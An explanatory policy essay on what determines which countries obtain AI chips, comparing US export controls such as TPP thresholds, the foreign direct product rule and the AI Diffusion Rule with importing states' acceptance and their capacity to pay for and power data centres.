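# What Decides Which Countries Get AI Chips: Export Controls or Importing States' Acceptance

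## How does an AI chip get from its maker to a data centre in another country?

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence models. Their owners install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between machines. American companies design most of the world's AI chips and a single Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, so almost every country that wants them must import them. Since October 2022 the US government has limited who may buy them through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or customers. Importing governments can also refuse chips, and many countries could not pay for or power large numbers of them even if every government agreed. Exporting states' rules on who may buy chips are therefore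 one explanation of where the chips go. Another is importing states' willingness to let them in and capacity to use them.

### What the chips do, and why numbers matter

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does this with a few fast, versatile cores, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, spreads the work over thousands of simpler cores that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at the same time. GPUs were first made for video games, and Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, later added circuits for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of these circuits, from 2017. Each one multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, which took 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock. Google's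 TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same kind of work.

The largest AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In the section of its annual report titled *Business*, Nvidia describes linking hundreds of thousands of GPUs into what is effectively one giant computer. Chips have improved, but developers have also kept using more of them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in the computing power used to train AI came from using more chips, 27% from using faster chips and 33% from training for longer.

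Developers still need chips after training a model, because every answer it gives takes chip time. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that the compute (computing power) available to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Roughly half of the 2025 total went to serving users.

### From a design in California to a rack abroad

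Nvidia designed the H100, for example, which it launched in 2022, but owns no factory that could make it. It sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto silicon discs, mainly in Taiwan, with lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds those machines.

The processor also needs memory that can supply numbers as fast as it multiplies them. High-bandwidth memory does this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it and ship it to TSMC, which mounts the memory and processor on one base. This step is called advanced packaging, and Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts it among the three key inputs to an AI chip. A delay at any of these steps can hold up the others, and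 so few firms carry out each one that a shortage at any step soon causes a shortage of chips everywhere.

Finished H100 chips are installed in servers, typically eight to a server. Nvidia assembles some servers itself, but *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) concludes that most come from other companies such as Dell and Supermicro; one 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own H100 servers at only a fifth of its data centre revenue. Nvidia's direct customers therefore include server makers, system integrators and distributors as well as the companies that will run the chips. Nvidia says its supply chain is concentrated mainly in Asia and is expanding in the United States and Latin America. Once assembled, the servers go to the data centre, where installation can take weeks or months.

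Other American designs follow much the same path. Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, another US chip designer, which places the orders with TSMC. Google keeps most of the chips for its own data centres. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, uses a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips because US controls restricted its access to TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

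### The decisions that can stop it

An H100 can fail to arrive for four quite different reasons, and different people are responsible for each.

The US government can refuse the export licence through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department.

Nvidia can sell the chip to another buyer, and may well do so because supply is short. "Cloud GPUs are sold out," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when Nvidia (2025) reported its results that November. The tightest bottleneck at the time was probably high-bandwidth memory, and a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the largest he had seen in 25 years in the industry. Nvidia (2026) reported data centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, up 117% in a year, and Epoch AI still described demand as ahead of supply in November. A buyer whose chips are licensed for export therefore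 still has to wait its turn. The US government now also requires companies that want to sell certain chips to China to certify that the sale will not leave American customers with fewer chips or longer waits, under a 2026 rule analysed by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

The importing state can keep the chip out. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved foreign customers, including Chinese ones, buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Early the next year Chip Briefing (2026), an industry newsletter, reported that H200 production had paused because Beijing was blocking the chips.

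The buyer may also be unable to pay for the chips or power them. Huang has said that Nvidia sold four million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or about $25,000 each. By one estimate that You and colleagues cite, a complete eight-chip server costs about 38% more than the chips inside it. Ten thousand H100s would then cost around $250 million, or $345 million in servers, not counting the building. Electricity can be harder to get than money. A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips do. Ten thousand current chips therefore need about 20 megawatts around the clock, and they stay in storage where the grid cannot supply it.

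### Counting chips of different power

Governments and researchers both need a way to add up unlike chips, and they have settled on different units.

Researchers mostly count AI chips in H100-equivalents. They divide the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. (An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers eight binary digits long. Such short numbers are less precise, but this does little harm to AI models.) Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds of an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910C is a little under four-fifths, on You and colleagues' assumptions.

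US law uses total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies.

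An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure counts multiplication and addition separately, so it equals 2 × MacTOPS, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is practically the same. When different bit lengths give different results, the chip's TPP is the highest one. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but that speed doesn't count towards TPP.

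The most important threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can fall into the same category if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without this rule, a maker could avoid the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The Bureau of Industry and Security regulations of August 2026 require licence applicants to add up the TPP of all the chips they want to ship, which for a thousand H100s is about 15.8 million.

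Both units are limited because they measure only rated speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that TPP leaves out memory size and bandwidth, which matter a great deal in AI. On their figures, the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, has only about 15% of the TPP of an H200. Nvidia cut its memory much less, so TPP understates how well the H20 runs finished models, where memory is often the limit. Sums of H100-equivalents are reasonable for comparing national stocks, where the gaps are large, but much less so for judging what a chip is worth to a particular buyer.

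### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An H100 may travel from Taiwan to a data centre in Abu Dhabi without ever entering the United States. The US still claims authority over it, chiefly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods that companies abroad make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) contains several versions of the rule for different goods and destinations. The version for AI chips applies only if a chip meets two tests.

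One concerns how the chip was made. It must belong to a controlled category, such as chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It must also be the "direct product" of listed US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's one-table summary, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. A single essential machine made with listed US technology can therefore bring all of a plant's advanced chips under the rule.

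The other test is whether the seller knows, or has good reason to believe, that the chip is going to one of the listed countries, or to a company anywhere in the world that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is under such an embargo, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company falls under the rule even when it buys for a data centre in Malaysia.

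A chip that meets both tests becomes subject to US export regulations, which does not in itself ban its export. The exporter must then determine whether selling that chip to that customer requires a licence, and the licence requirements have changed repeatedly since 2022. The foreign direct product rule itself has lasted longer, and was still in the Bureau of Industry and Security regulations in August 2026.

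A Taiwanese manufacturer would obey the rule mostly because leading-edge factories can hardly operate without American machines and design software, and a company that defied it would risk losing those supplies. The rule has affected Huawei, which, according to You and colleagues, relied on TSMC for the processor part of its Ascend chips, and on imported high-bandwidth memory, until the US government tightened the relevant controls.

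### Where a chip sits, who owns it and who uses it

A rack of H100s can be located in Malaysia, owned by an American cloud company and used to run models for a developer in Japan. The number of AI chips Malaysia has therefore depends on whether they are counted by location, ownership or use, and people often switch between these in public debate.

Customs records are the best evidence of where chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists the group's databases, including one that uses these records and domestic production to estimate where chips end up. A chip designer's accounts are a poorer guide because the designer records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler in a third country.

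Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, with Oracle sometimes added. Ownership figures count chips by company, and a company may build data centres in any country. Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments support in the national interest. Even these projects seem to belong mostly to companies rather than states.

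The company that uses a chip may not own it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents but owned very little of that hardware. It rented from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. A chip can also be rented more than once, since Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers.

Throughout the supply chain, what a country's companies supply can differ from what takes place on its soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records both for each country. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four take place in Vietnam. According to the report, neither kind of link gives a government control by itself.

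An importing state's customs officers can stop a chip at the border, and a US licence can depend on the buyer's parent company as well as the destination. With remote access, a user runs chips in another country over a network, so nothing passes through customs. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the US controls they studied, which run to 2025, did not prevent users in a restricted country from renting chips in an unrestricted one.

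## What do the two explanations claim, and what would tell them apart?

Both explanations start from the same supply chain and obstacles: licences, sellers with too few chips, importing governments, and shortages of money or electricity. They differ on which obstacle usually sets the number of chips a country gets. In the exporter-side explanation, importers would take many more chips than they receive, and exporting states' rules set the number. In the importer-side explanation, most countries could buy more chips than they do, and the number depends on what their governments let in and what they can pay for, power and operate. Much of the theory behind both is older than the chip controls and is about bank transfers, aircraft carriers and company laboratories.

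### The exporter-side explanation

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argued that many economic networks run through a few hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can shut others out of the whole network. They called this the chokepoint effect. Their argument challenged the view that trade makes countries roughly equally dependent on one another, so that none can coerce the others. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice by its aim of gaining a bargaining advantage, so a government may close a hub mainly to get something for reopening it.

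To get from there to AI chips takes several premises, and each could fail separately.

The trade has to pass through firms that buyers can't avoid. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange payments. It grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016, because each bank that joined made it more useful to the rest. Their counterexample is oil, which has so many sellers that no one can control the market from a single point. Advanced chips look much more like SWIFT than oil, although their supply is concentrated mostly because they are expensive and difficult to make.

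The exporting government also needs legal authority over the hub and an agency that can use that authority. Having the hub on its territory isn't enough. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but the European Union couldn't exploit it as Washington could because it had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. The United States could spy on internet traffic passing through American companies, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. For chips, the United States has legal authority through the foreign direct product rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use it.

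States that share the hubs have to act together, as the United States must with Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes their cooperation to shared worry about Chinese capabilities and to alliance politics. Neither is guaranteed to last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that Washington's policy changes have left its supply chain partners unable to plan.

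For export controls to decide which countries get AI chips, the chips must stay where the exporting government licensed them to go. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this requires checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and preventing excluded users from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips. Export controls alone do not give a government any of these abilities.

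The remaining premise, which often goes unstated, is that importers want more chips than the rules allow. If they don't, the rules don't limit how many they get. Farrell and Newman address this in general terms. They argue that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that a government fearing exclusion may try to leave before that happens.

The comparison with payments is also weaker because a bank cut off from SWIFT loses access to its messaging system immediately, while a country cut off from Nvidia can keep using its installed chips for years. Export controls therefore act on what a country adds to its stock, and their effect grows slowly as its older chips fall behind the newer ones other countries buy.

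None of this shows how many chips an exporting country will license. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, interviewed companies, officials and analysts in several countries and identified three American strategies. Supporters of "control" want to keep the best chips within a small group of allies, supporters of "diffusion" want to sell widely before Chinese suppliers can establish themselves, and supporters of "leverage" want to trade chips for concessions. If the diffusion camp won completely, the US would keep its legal power over the trade, but that power would no longer explain much about which countries get chips, since almost every buyer would get a licence.

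Chatham House makes a different objection, that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint for AI development because better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models at low cost, but accepts that controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. The objection matters for where AI capability spreads, but it doesn't settle which countries get chips, since a country with better algorithms might well want more chips.

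### The importer-side explanation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) asked why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting while others, who know all about it, do not. His answer, adoption-capacity theory, is that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. Aircraft carriers illustrate both requirements. They cost so much that only rich and powerful countries have them, but money doesn't guarantee success, since the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Britain invented the carrier in 1918 but at first used its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships.

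Horowitz's theory applies once states have "the necessary exposure" to an innovation, a phrase that a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes from his book. He therefore took access largely for granted, but access is what is in dispute with AI chips. His theory can't establish that countries are free to buy chips, though it can help explain why those that are free to buy end up with different numbers of them.

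Horowitz later applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He reasoned that if the necessary hardware stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, AI would spread only through deliberate steps such as trade, agreements between governments or espionage. That was a good guess for the largest projects. He also noted that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. This is still true of generating a single answer, but a company with many users needs large numbers of chips to serve them.

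The organisational half of the theory applies less well to chips. A navy has to learn to operate its own carriers, whereas a country can host a data centre that Microsoft builds, owns and runs. Microsoft then provides the organisation along with the chips, and the country mainly has to supply land, electricity and permission. Skills matter more when local companies are supposed to use the chips.

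Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about that wider use. A round-table review in Asia Policy (2025) summarises his reasoning that AI will benefit the country that spreads computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy, which favours the United States over China, which is preoccupied with a few leading industries. The reviewer adds that this depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, one that changes most industries, as electricity did. Ding was explaining national power rather than chip imports, but his reasoning implies that a country where few companies have anyone who can put AI to work will have less use for chips, even if US export controls allow it to buy them.

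Such skills are hard to acquire quickly. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, introduced that term for a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows, so it builds up over time, and hiring a few experts or consultants can't quickly replace it. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may suffer "lockout", where it no longer knows enough to see what it is missing and catching up gets more expensive. For countries and AI chips, absorptive capacity also includes money, buildings and power, but Cohen and Levinthal's argument covers only what people know. A government with enough cash can buy generators much faster than it can acquire ten years' experience of running large computers.

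*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) treats power, cooling and network connections as the main constraint on where AI can run, and argues that regions with weak grids or little water face real barriers however good their software is. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, comes closest to testing this view against export controls. It worked out what each country would need to train its own language model. Every version needed far fewer than 50,000 processors, a ceiling often discussed in debates about controls, so the study concluded that controls were not the obstacle. Hardware efficiency determined whether a project was affordable, and much larger clusters would have required substantial upgrades to the national grid. This is decent evidence about modest national projects, but not about what would happen if Brazil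 wanted to compete with OpenAI, because the projects studied were too small to reach the ceiling.

So far the importer-side explanation has covered countries that can't use more chips. Acceptance concerns governments that could use more but refuse them, and Horowitz, Ding, and Cohen and Levinthal do little to explain such refusals. The end of Farrell and Newman's article is a better theoretical source. They expected states that feared a chokepoint to isolate themselves from the network or build another, and they cited China's reaction when the US excluded ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from its supply chains in 2018. A government that refuses foreign chips to protect its own chipmakers is behaving much as they predicted.

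Scholars have debated a similar question about nuclear weapons for decades. Some explain the spread of the bomb by supply, meaning which states could obtain the materials, technology and expertise. Others explain it by demand, meaning which states felt threatened enough or wanted the prestige. Horowitz's chapter on the subject allows for both, since the enormous cost kept many states from building a bomb, while others that could have built one relied on an alliance with the United States instead. Neither group has warheads, so counting warheads can't distinguish them. Researchers have to measure the ability to build a weapon separately from the wish for one, and the same applies to chips. Papers on AI policy also draw on the nuclear comparison. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who describes the chip controls as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation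 regime", and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only states in compliance with an international agreement should be able to import the most advanced chips.

### A simple model of the limits

A small piece of arithmetic makes the disagreement more exact. Take one importing country and one year, and count in thousands of H100-equivalents:

legal flow = min(E, S, A, K)

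E is the number of chips the exporting state licenses, S the number sellers allocate to the country, A the number its government admits, and K the number the country can pay for and power. "Min" means the smallest of the four, which is the binding constraint.

Suppose E = 100, S = 90, A = 40 and K = 70. The country then gets 40. These figures are invented, and the table shows what happens when they change.

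| Change from the starting case | E | S | A | K | Legal flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Exporter doubles its licences | 200 | 90 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Importer admits twice as many | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Importer also builds more power supply | 100 | 90 | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| Exporter cuts its licences to 60 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Exporter cuts its licences to 20 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 70 | 20 |

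Doubling the licences doesn't increase the flow, because the importing government was already turning chips away. If that government raises the number it admits from 40 to 80, the flow rises only to 70, where the country runs out of money or power. More power supply would have made no difference at the start, but it would now allow another 10 chips. The shortfall therefore can't be divided into percentages caused by each limit, but one can ask which limit binds and how far it could move before another took over.

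In the last two rows, cutting licences from 100 to 60 doesn't change the flow, but cutting them to 20 halves it. Any party can stop the trade alone, but none can raise it above the others' limits. In the starting case, it is therefore true both that licensing more chips won't help and that the US could still cut the country off. In arguments about US policy, people often use one of these claims to refute the other.

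The formula assumes that plenty of one factor can't make up for a lack of another. This seems right for the chips themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that without specialised hardware, no amount of skills training, regulatory reform or national strategy will let a country train large models of its own. In other cases the assumption is too strict. A rich buyer can pay in advance for a better place in Nvidia's queue, so a higher K can raise S.

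National totals can also mislead. Suppose one company in a country has licences for 100 chips but power for only 20, while another has power for 60 but licences for only 10. The national totals are licences for 110 chips and power for 80, so the flow would appear to be 80 chips, limited by electricity. The real flow is 20 + 10 = 30, and licensing 50 more chips to the second company would raise it to 80. The formula therefore works properly only for one buyer at a time. It also works for only one type of chip at a time, because a government may admit one Nvidia model and refuse another, and licences differ by model too.

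S links countries' access to chips because, while chips are scarce, more for one country means fewer for others. According to CEPA, a US think tank that studies European policy, Senate Democrats attacked the Trump administration's chip deals with Gulf states partly because American developers needed the same chips. A new licence for a Gulf buyer could therefore reduce the supply to a country whose own licences haven't changed.

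The formula leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, so a country may have access to far more computing power than its legal flow suggests.

### What to look for

Each binding constraint should leave different traces.

| Binding constraint | If the exporter licenses more | If the importer admits more | Licences already issued | Local price against the price abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
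| Exporter's licences (E) | Flow rises | No change | Buyers use them all | Higher |
| Sellers' allocation (S) | No change | No change | Some go unused | High in both places |
| Importer's approval (A) | No change | Flow rises | Some go unused | Higher if local buyers want the chips |
| Money and power (K) | No change | No change | Some go unused | About the same |

The most direct test is to find a time when either export controls or the importing state's acceptance changed, and check whether chip imports changed too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that in January 2026 the US government moved H200-class and weaker chips for eligible Chinese buyers from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. If licences had been the binding constraint, imports should have risen once buyers obtained licences. But Beijing blocked many of the chips, which suggests that China's acceptance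 was the binding constraint, at least for the H200.

Timing can distort such a test. When queues are long, chips may arrive many months after they are licensed. Buyers who expect new controls also stock up beforehand, so imports jump before the rule and fall after it, and comparing the two periods exaggerates the rule's effect. If a restriction changes nothing, we can conclude only that it wasn't tight enough to bind, as with the cut from 100 to 60.

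Another test is to compare countries that face the same export rules. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor dropped before companies had to comply, would have made this unusually easy. The rule let 18 favoured places import without limit and gave each country in a large middle group the same basic quota, 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027 (Harithas 2025, *The AI Diffusion Framework*). Nobody would expect Yemen, which was in the middle group with Switzerland, to use its quota, which would have cost about $1.25 billion. Export rules could not have explained the difference between the two countries' imports. Among the 18, any difference would have had to come from sellers, importing governments or capacity.

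The reverse comparison is between countries with similar wealth and power supplies that the exporter treats differently. These are harder to find, because exporters do not grant eligibility at random. Harithas reports that the United States already had over half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and that it and the favoured group together had more than three quarters. The favoured countries were mostly rich allies with good grids and strong institutions, so they would probably have had more chips than the rest even without export controls. Finding that eligible countries have more chips is therefore weak evidence for the exporter-side explanation, although its supporters can fairly reply that they would expect this result.

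Prices help to separate countries that want more chips from countries that don't. If an H100 costs much more in one country than in its neighbours, after allowing for tax and transport, buyers there want chips they can't easily get. Prices have to be compared between countries and not only between years, because a worldwide shortage raises them everywhere. A high price doesn't identify the government responsible, since an export ban and an import ban both make chips scarce and expensive. Unused licences are better evidence of which government is responsible. If local companies hold valid licences and pay high prices on the black market but still can't bring licensed chips through customs, their own government is the obstacle.

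Both explanations can become circular if used carelessly. Horowitz admits that it can be hard to know whether an organisation is able to adopt a technology until it has tried. If we infer that a country lacks capacity because it has few chips, we can't then use that lack of capacity to explain why it has few chips. The evidence for K has to come from elsewhere, such as spare electricity or signed financing, and the evidence for A has to come from customs records and instructions to buyers. A published licensing policy isn't enough evidence of what the exporter allows either, since an agency can announce case-by-case review and then approve very little.

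### When one limit changes another

The main difficulty with every test above is that the model treats E, S, A and K as separate numbers, but governments and companies react to one another.

Export controls can make an importing government less willing to rely on foreign chips. Harithas expected this of the countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. They had watched US controls grow by nearly a thousand pages in 30 months, and he thought some might together build a modest set of their own AI technologies to reduce their exposure to Washington. Chatham House similarly advises countries friendly to the US to be careful about depending on systems they do not control. These countries had a new reason for caution in mid-2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the US government required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models,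 and international access to the more widely used of the two returned only on 1 July. Those restrictions applied to models, not chips, but a foreign government could reasonably conclude that relying on other US technology, including chips, carries a similar risk.

Another invented example shows how this confuses the evidence. Suppose an importer starts with E = 100, S = 90, A = 80 and K = 70, and so receives 70. In the second year, the exporter cuts E to 20 and the flow falls to 20. Alarmed, the importing government tells its companies to buy local chips, which lowers A to 10 in the third year. In the fourth year, the exporter restores E to 100, but the flow stays at 10. Someone who looks only at the fourth year will correctly find that the importer's refusal is the binding constraint, but could wrongly conclude that export controls had little to do with it.

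The controls can also be blamed for too much of the fall in A. Some of it might have happened anyway, since China was subsidising its own chipmakers years before the ZTE ban, and Farrell and Newman say only that the ban "appears to have precipitated" a rethink. Distrust doesn't always reduce purchases, either. A government that fears being cut off next year has good reason to buy as much as possible this year. Most countries also have no other supplier, so they may keep buying from one they resent. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2024 that China couldn't make enough advanced chips for itself and was unlikely to export many. I therefore expect distrust to reduce acceptance mainly in countries that have, or think they will soon have, chips of their own.

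Importers also influence exporters' decisions. A government that restricts chips for security reasons gives up little security by licensing one that the buyer can nearly make itself, and it gains revenue and takes sales from the buyer's industry. If exporters behave this way, they will tend to relax controls on a chip just as the importer's need for it fades. Flows will then barely respond to new licences, and eligibility will look unimportant because exporters chose to license the chips for which it mattered least.

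The H200 decision fits this pattern only loosely. The Hudson Institute, another US think tank, puts Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, behind even the H100 of 2022, so the United States offered China a better chip than China could make. But the January rule did not cover Nvidia's leading chips, which Hudson rates at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. China's refusal of the H200 is poor evidence that it would refuse those more powerful chips.

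Importers with money and electricity can also bargain for licences. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Gulf states' capital and energy as a large part of their appeal to American companies that are short of both, so a high K can raise E. The Diffusion Rule would have made some of this bargaining official. Companies from the middle group could have qualified for up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if they met strict security requirements, and their efforts to remove Chinese suppliers would have been closely scrutinised. The rule would also have limited sellers' allocations by requiring American companies with its broadest authorisation to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

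Over time, exclusion may reduce a country's capacity to use advanced chips. If Cohen and Levinthal's "lockout" applies to countries as it does to companies, engineers who never work with large clusters will be less able to run them when the controls end. Exclusion could also increase that capacity, since a country forced to manage with weak chips may train very good engineers, as Chatham House's account of DeepSeek suggests.

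The clearest evidence comes from changes in eligibility that the importer did not cause. Switzerland did not bring about the end of the Diffusion Rule, which followed a change of president in Washington, so a later rise in Swiss imports could not have caused its new eligibility. But the rule's quotas had never taken effect, so removing them could have changed little except companies' plans. Comparing different chips in the same country and month is often more practical. If a government turns away a licensed chip while its companies pay smugglers a premium for a more powerful one that the exporting country still bars, acceptance is limiting imports of the first chip and eligibility is limiting imports of the second.

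## What do exporting states' rules allow, and to whom?

In late 2022, a company exporting an AI chip mainly had to know how powerful the chip was and whether it was going to China. By the end of 2026, it also had to know where the buyer's parent company was headquartered, who would rent the chip once it was running and, for some sales, how many of the same chips Americans had bought. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added most of these tests after buyers or sellers found ways around earlier ones.

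### Which chips count

The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP, as BIS now calls the measure) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It made a similar change to the H100, so for about a year Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as an H100 on AI work.

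BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this by dropping the link-speed test. From 17 November 2023, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. BIS also introduced a performance-density limit of 5.92 TPP per square millimetre for data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

Under the density test, a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 must cover at least 810 square millimetres (4,800 ÷ 5.92) to keep its density below 5.92. That is about the size of an H100 and close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one piece. The chip would deliver less than a third of an H100's performance from about the same amount of silicon.

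A second, less strictly controlled category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just short of both thresholds. In April 2025 the government wrote to Nvidia directly to require a licence for exporting the chip, and a few months later it agreed to let sales resume.

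In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The rule required a licence for any buyer with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer was.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement by country and by company. Eighteen places, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import the chips almost freely. About two dozen arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. All other countries faced a national cap.

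The cap of 49,901 H100s, or about 790 million in TPP, did not cover every chip entering a middle-group country. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the cap. Companies could also apply to become trusted operators. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes how BIS opened an older scheme for approved buyers to data centres in October 2024, so that an operator could prove its security once instead of applying for a licence with every shipment. The Diffusion Rule split this status into two versions. Companies from the United States and the other favoured places could apply for a universal version, which let them build in any middle-group country as long as they kept at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the favoured places and no more than 7% in any one other country. Companies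 from the middle group could apply for a national version, with the limit of about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

Poland, for instance, was in the middle group. A US cloud company with two million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 140,000 of them there, almost three times the national cap, while a Polish company without trusted status would have had to share the cap with every other Polish buyer. The rule would therefore have limited the ownership of chips in Poland more tightly than their number.

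None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS took 18 months to issue the replacement.

### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

The announcement also cast doubt on the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers abroad, which BIS probably did not intend. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement from another part of the regulations into the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could question whether they still needed a licence to supply, for example, a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

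BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the 2023 requirement still applied and that non-enforcement had only ever covered sales to other buyers. The agency's H200 rule of January 2026 supports that reading, since it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China, which would be pointless if they needed no licence. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, treats the year exporters went without a clear statement as a real loophole. It notes that orders from Southeast Asia surged during that year, though nobody knows how many of those chips went to Chinese firms. The guidance also let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had, until further notice.

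The written rules on Chinese subsidiaries' eligibility did not change between May 2025 and May 2026, but some sellers may have behaved as if they had. This makes it hard to compare the rules with trade figures for that period.

### H200s for China, with conditions

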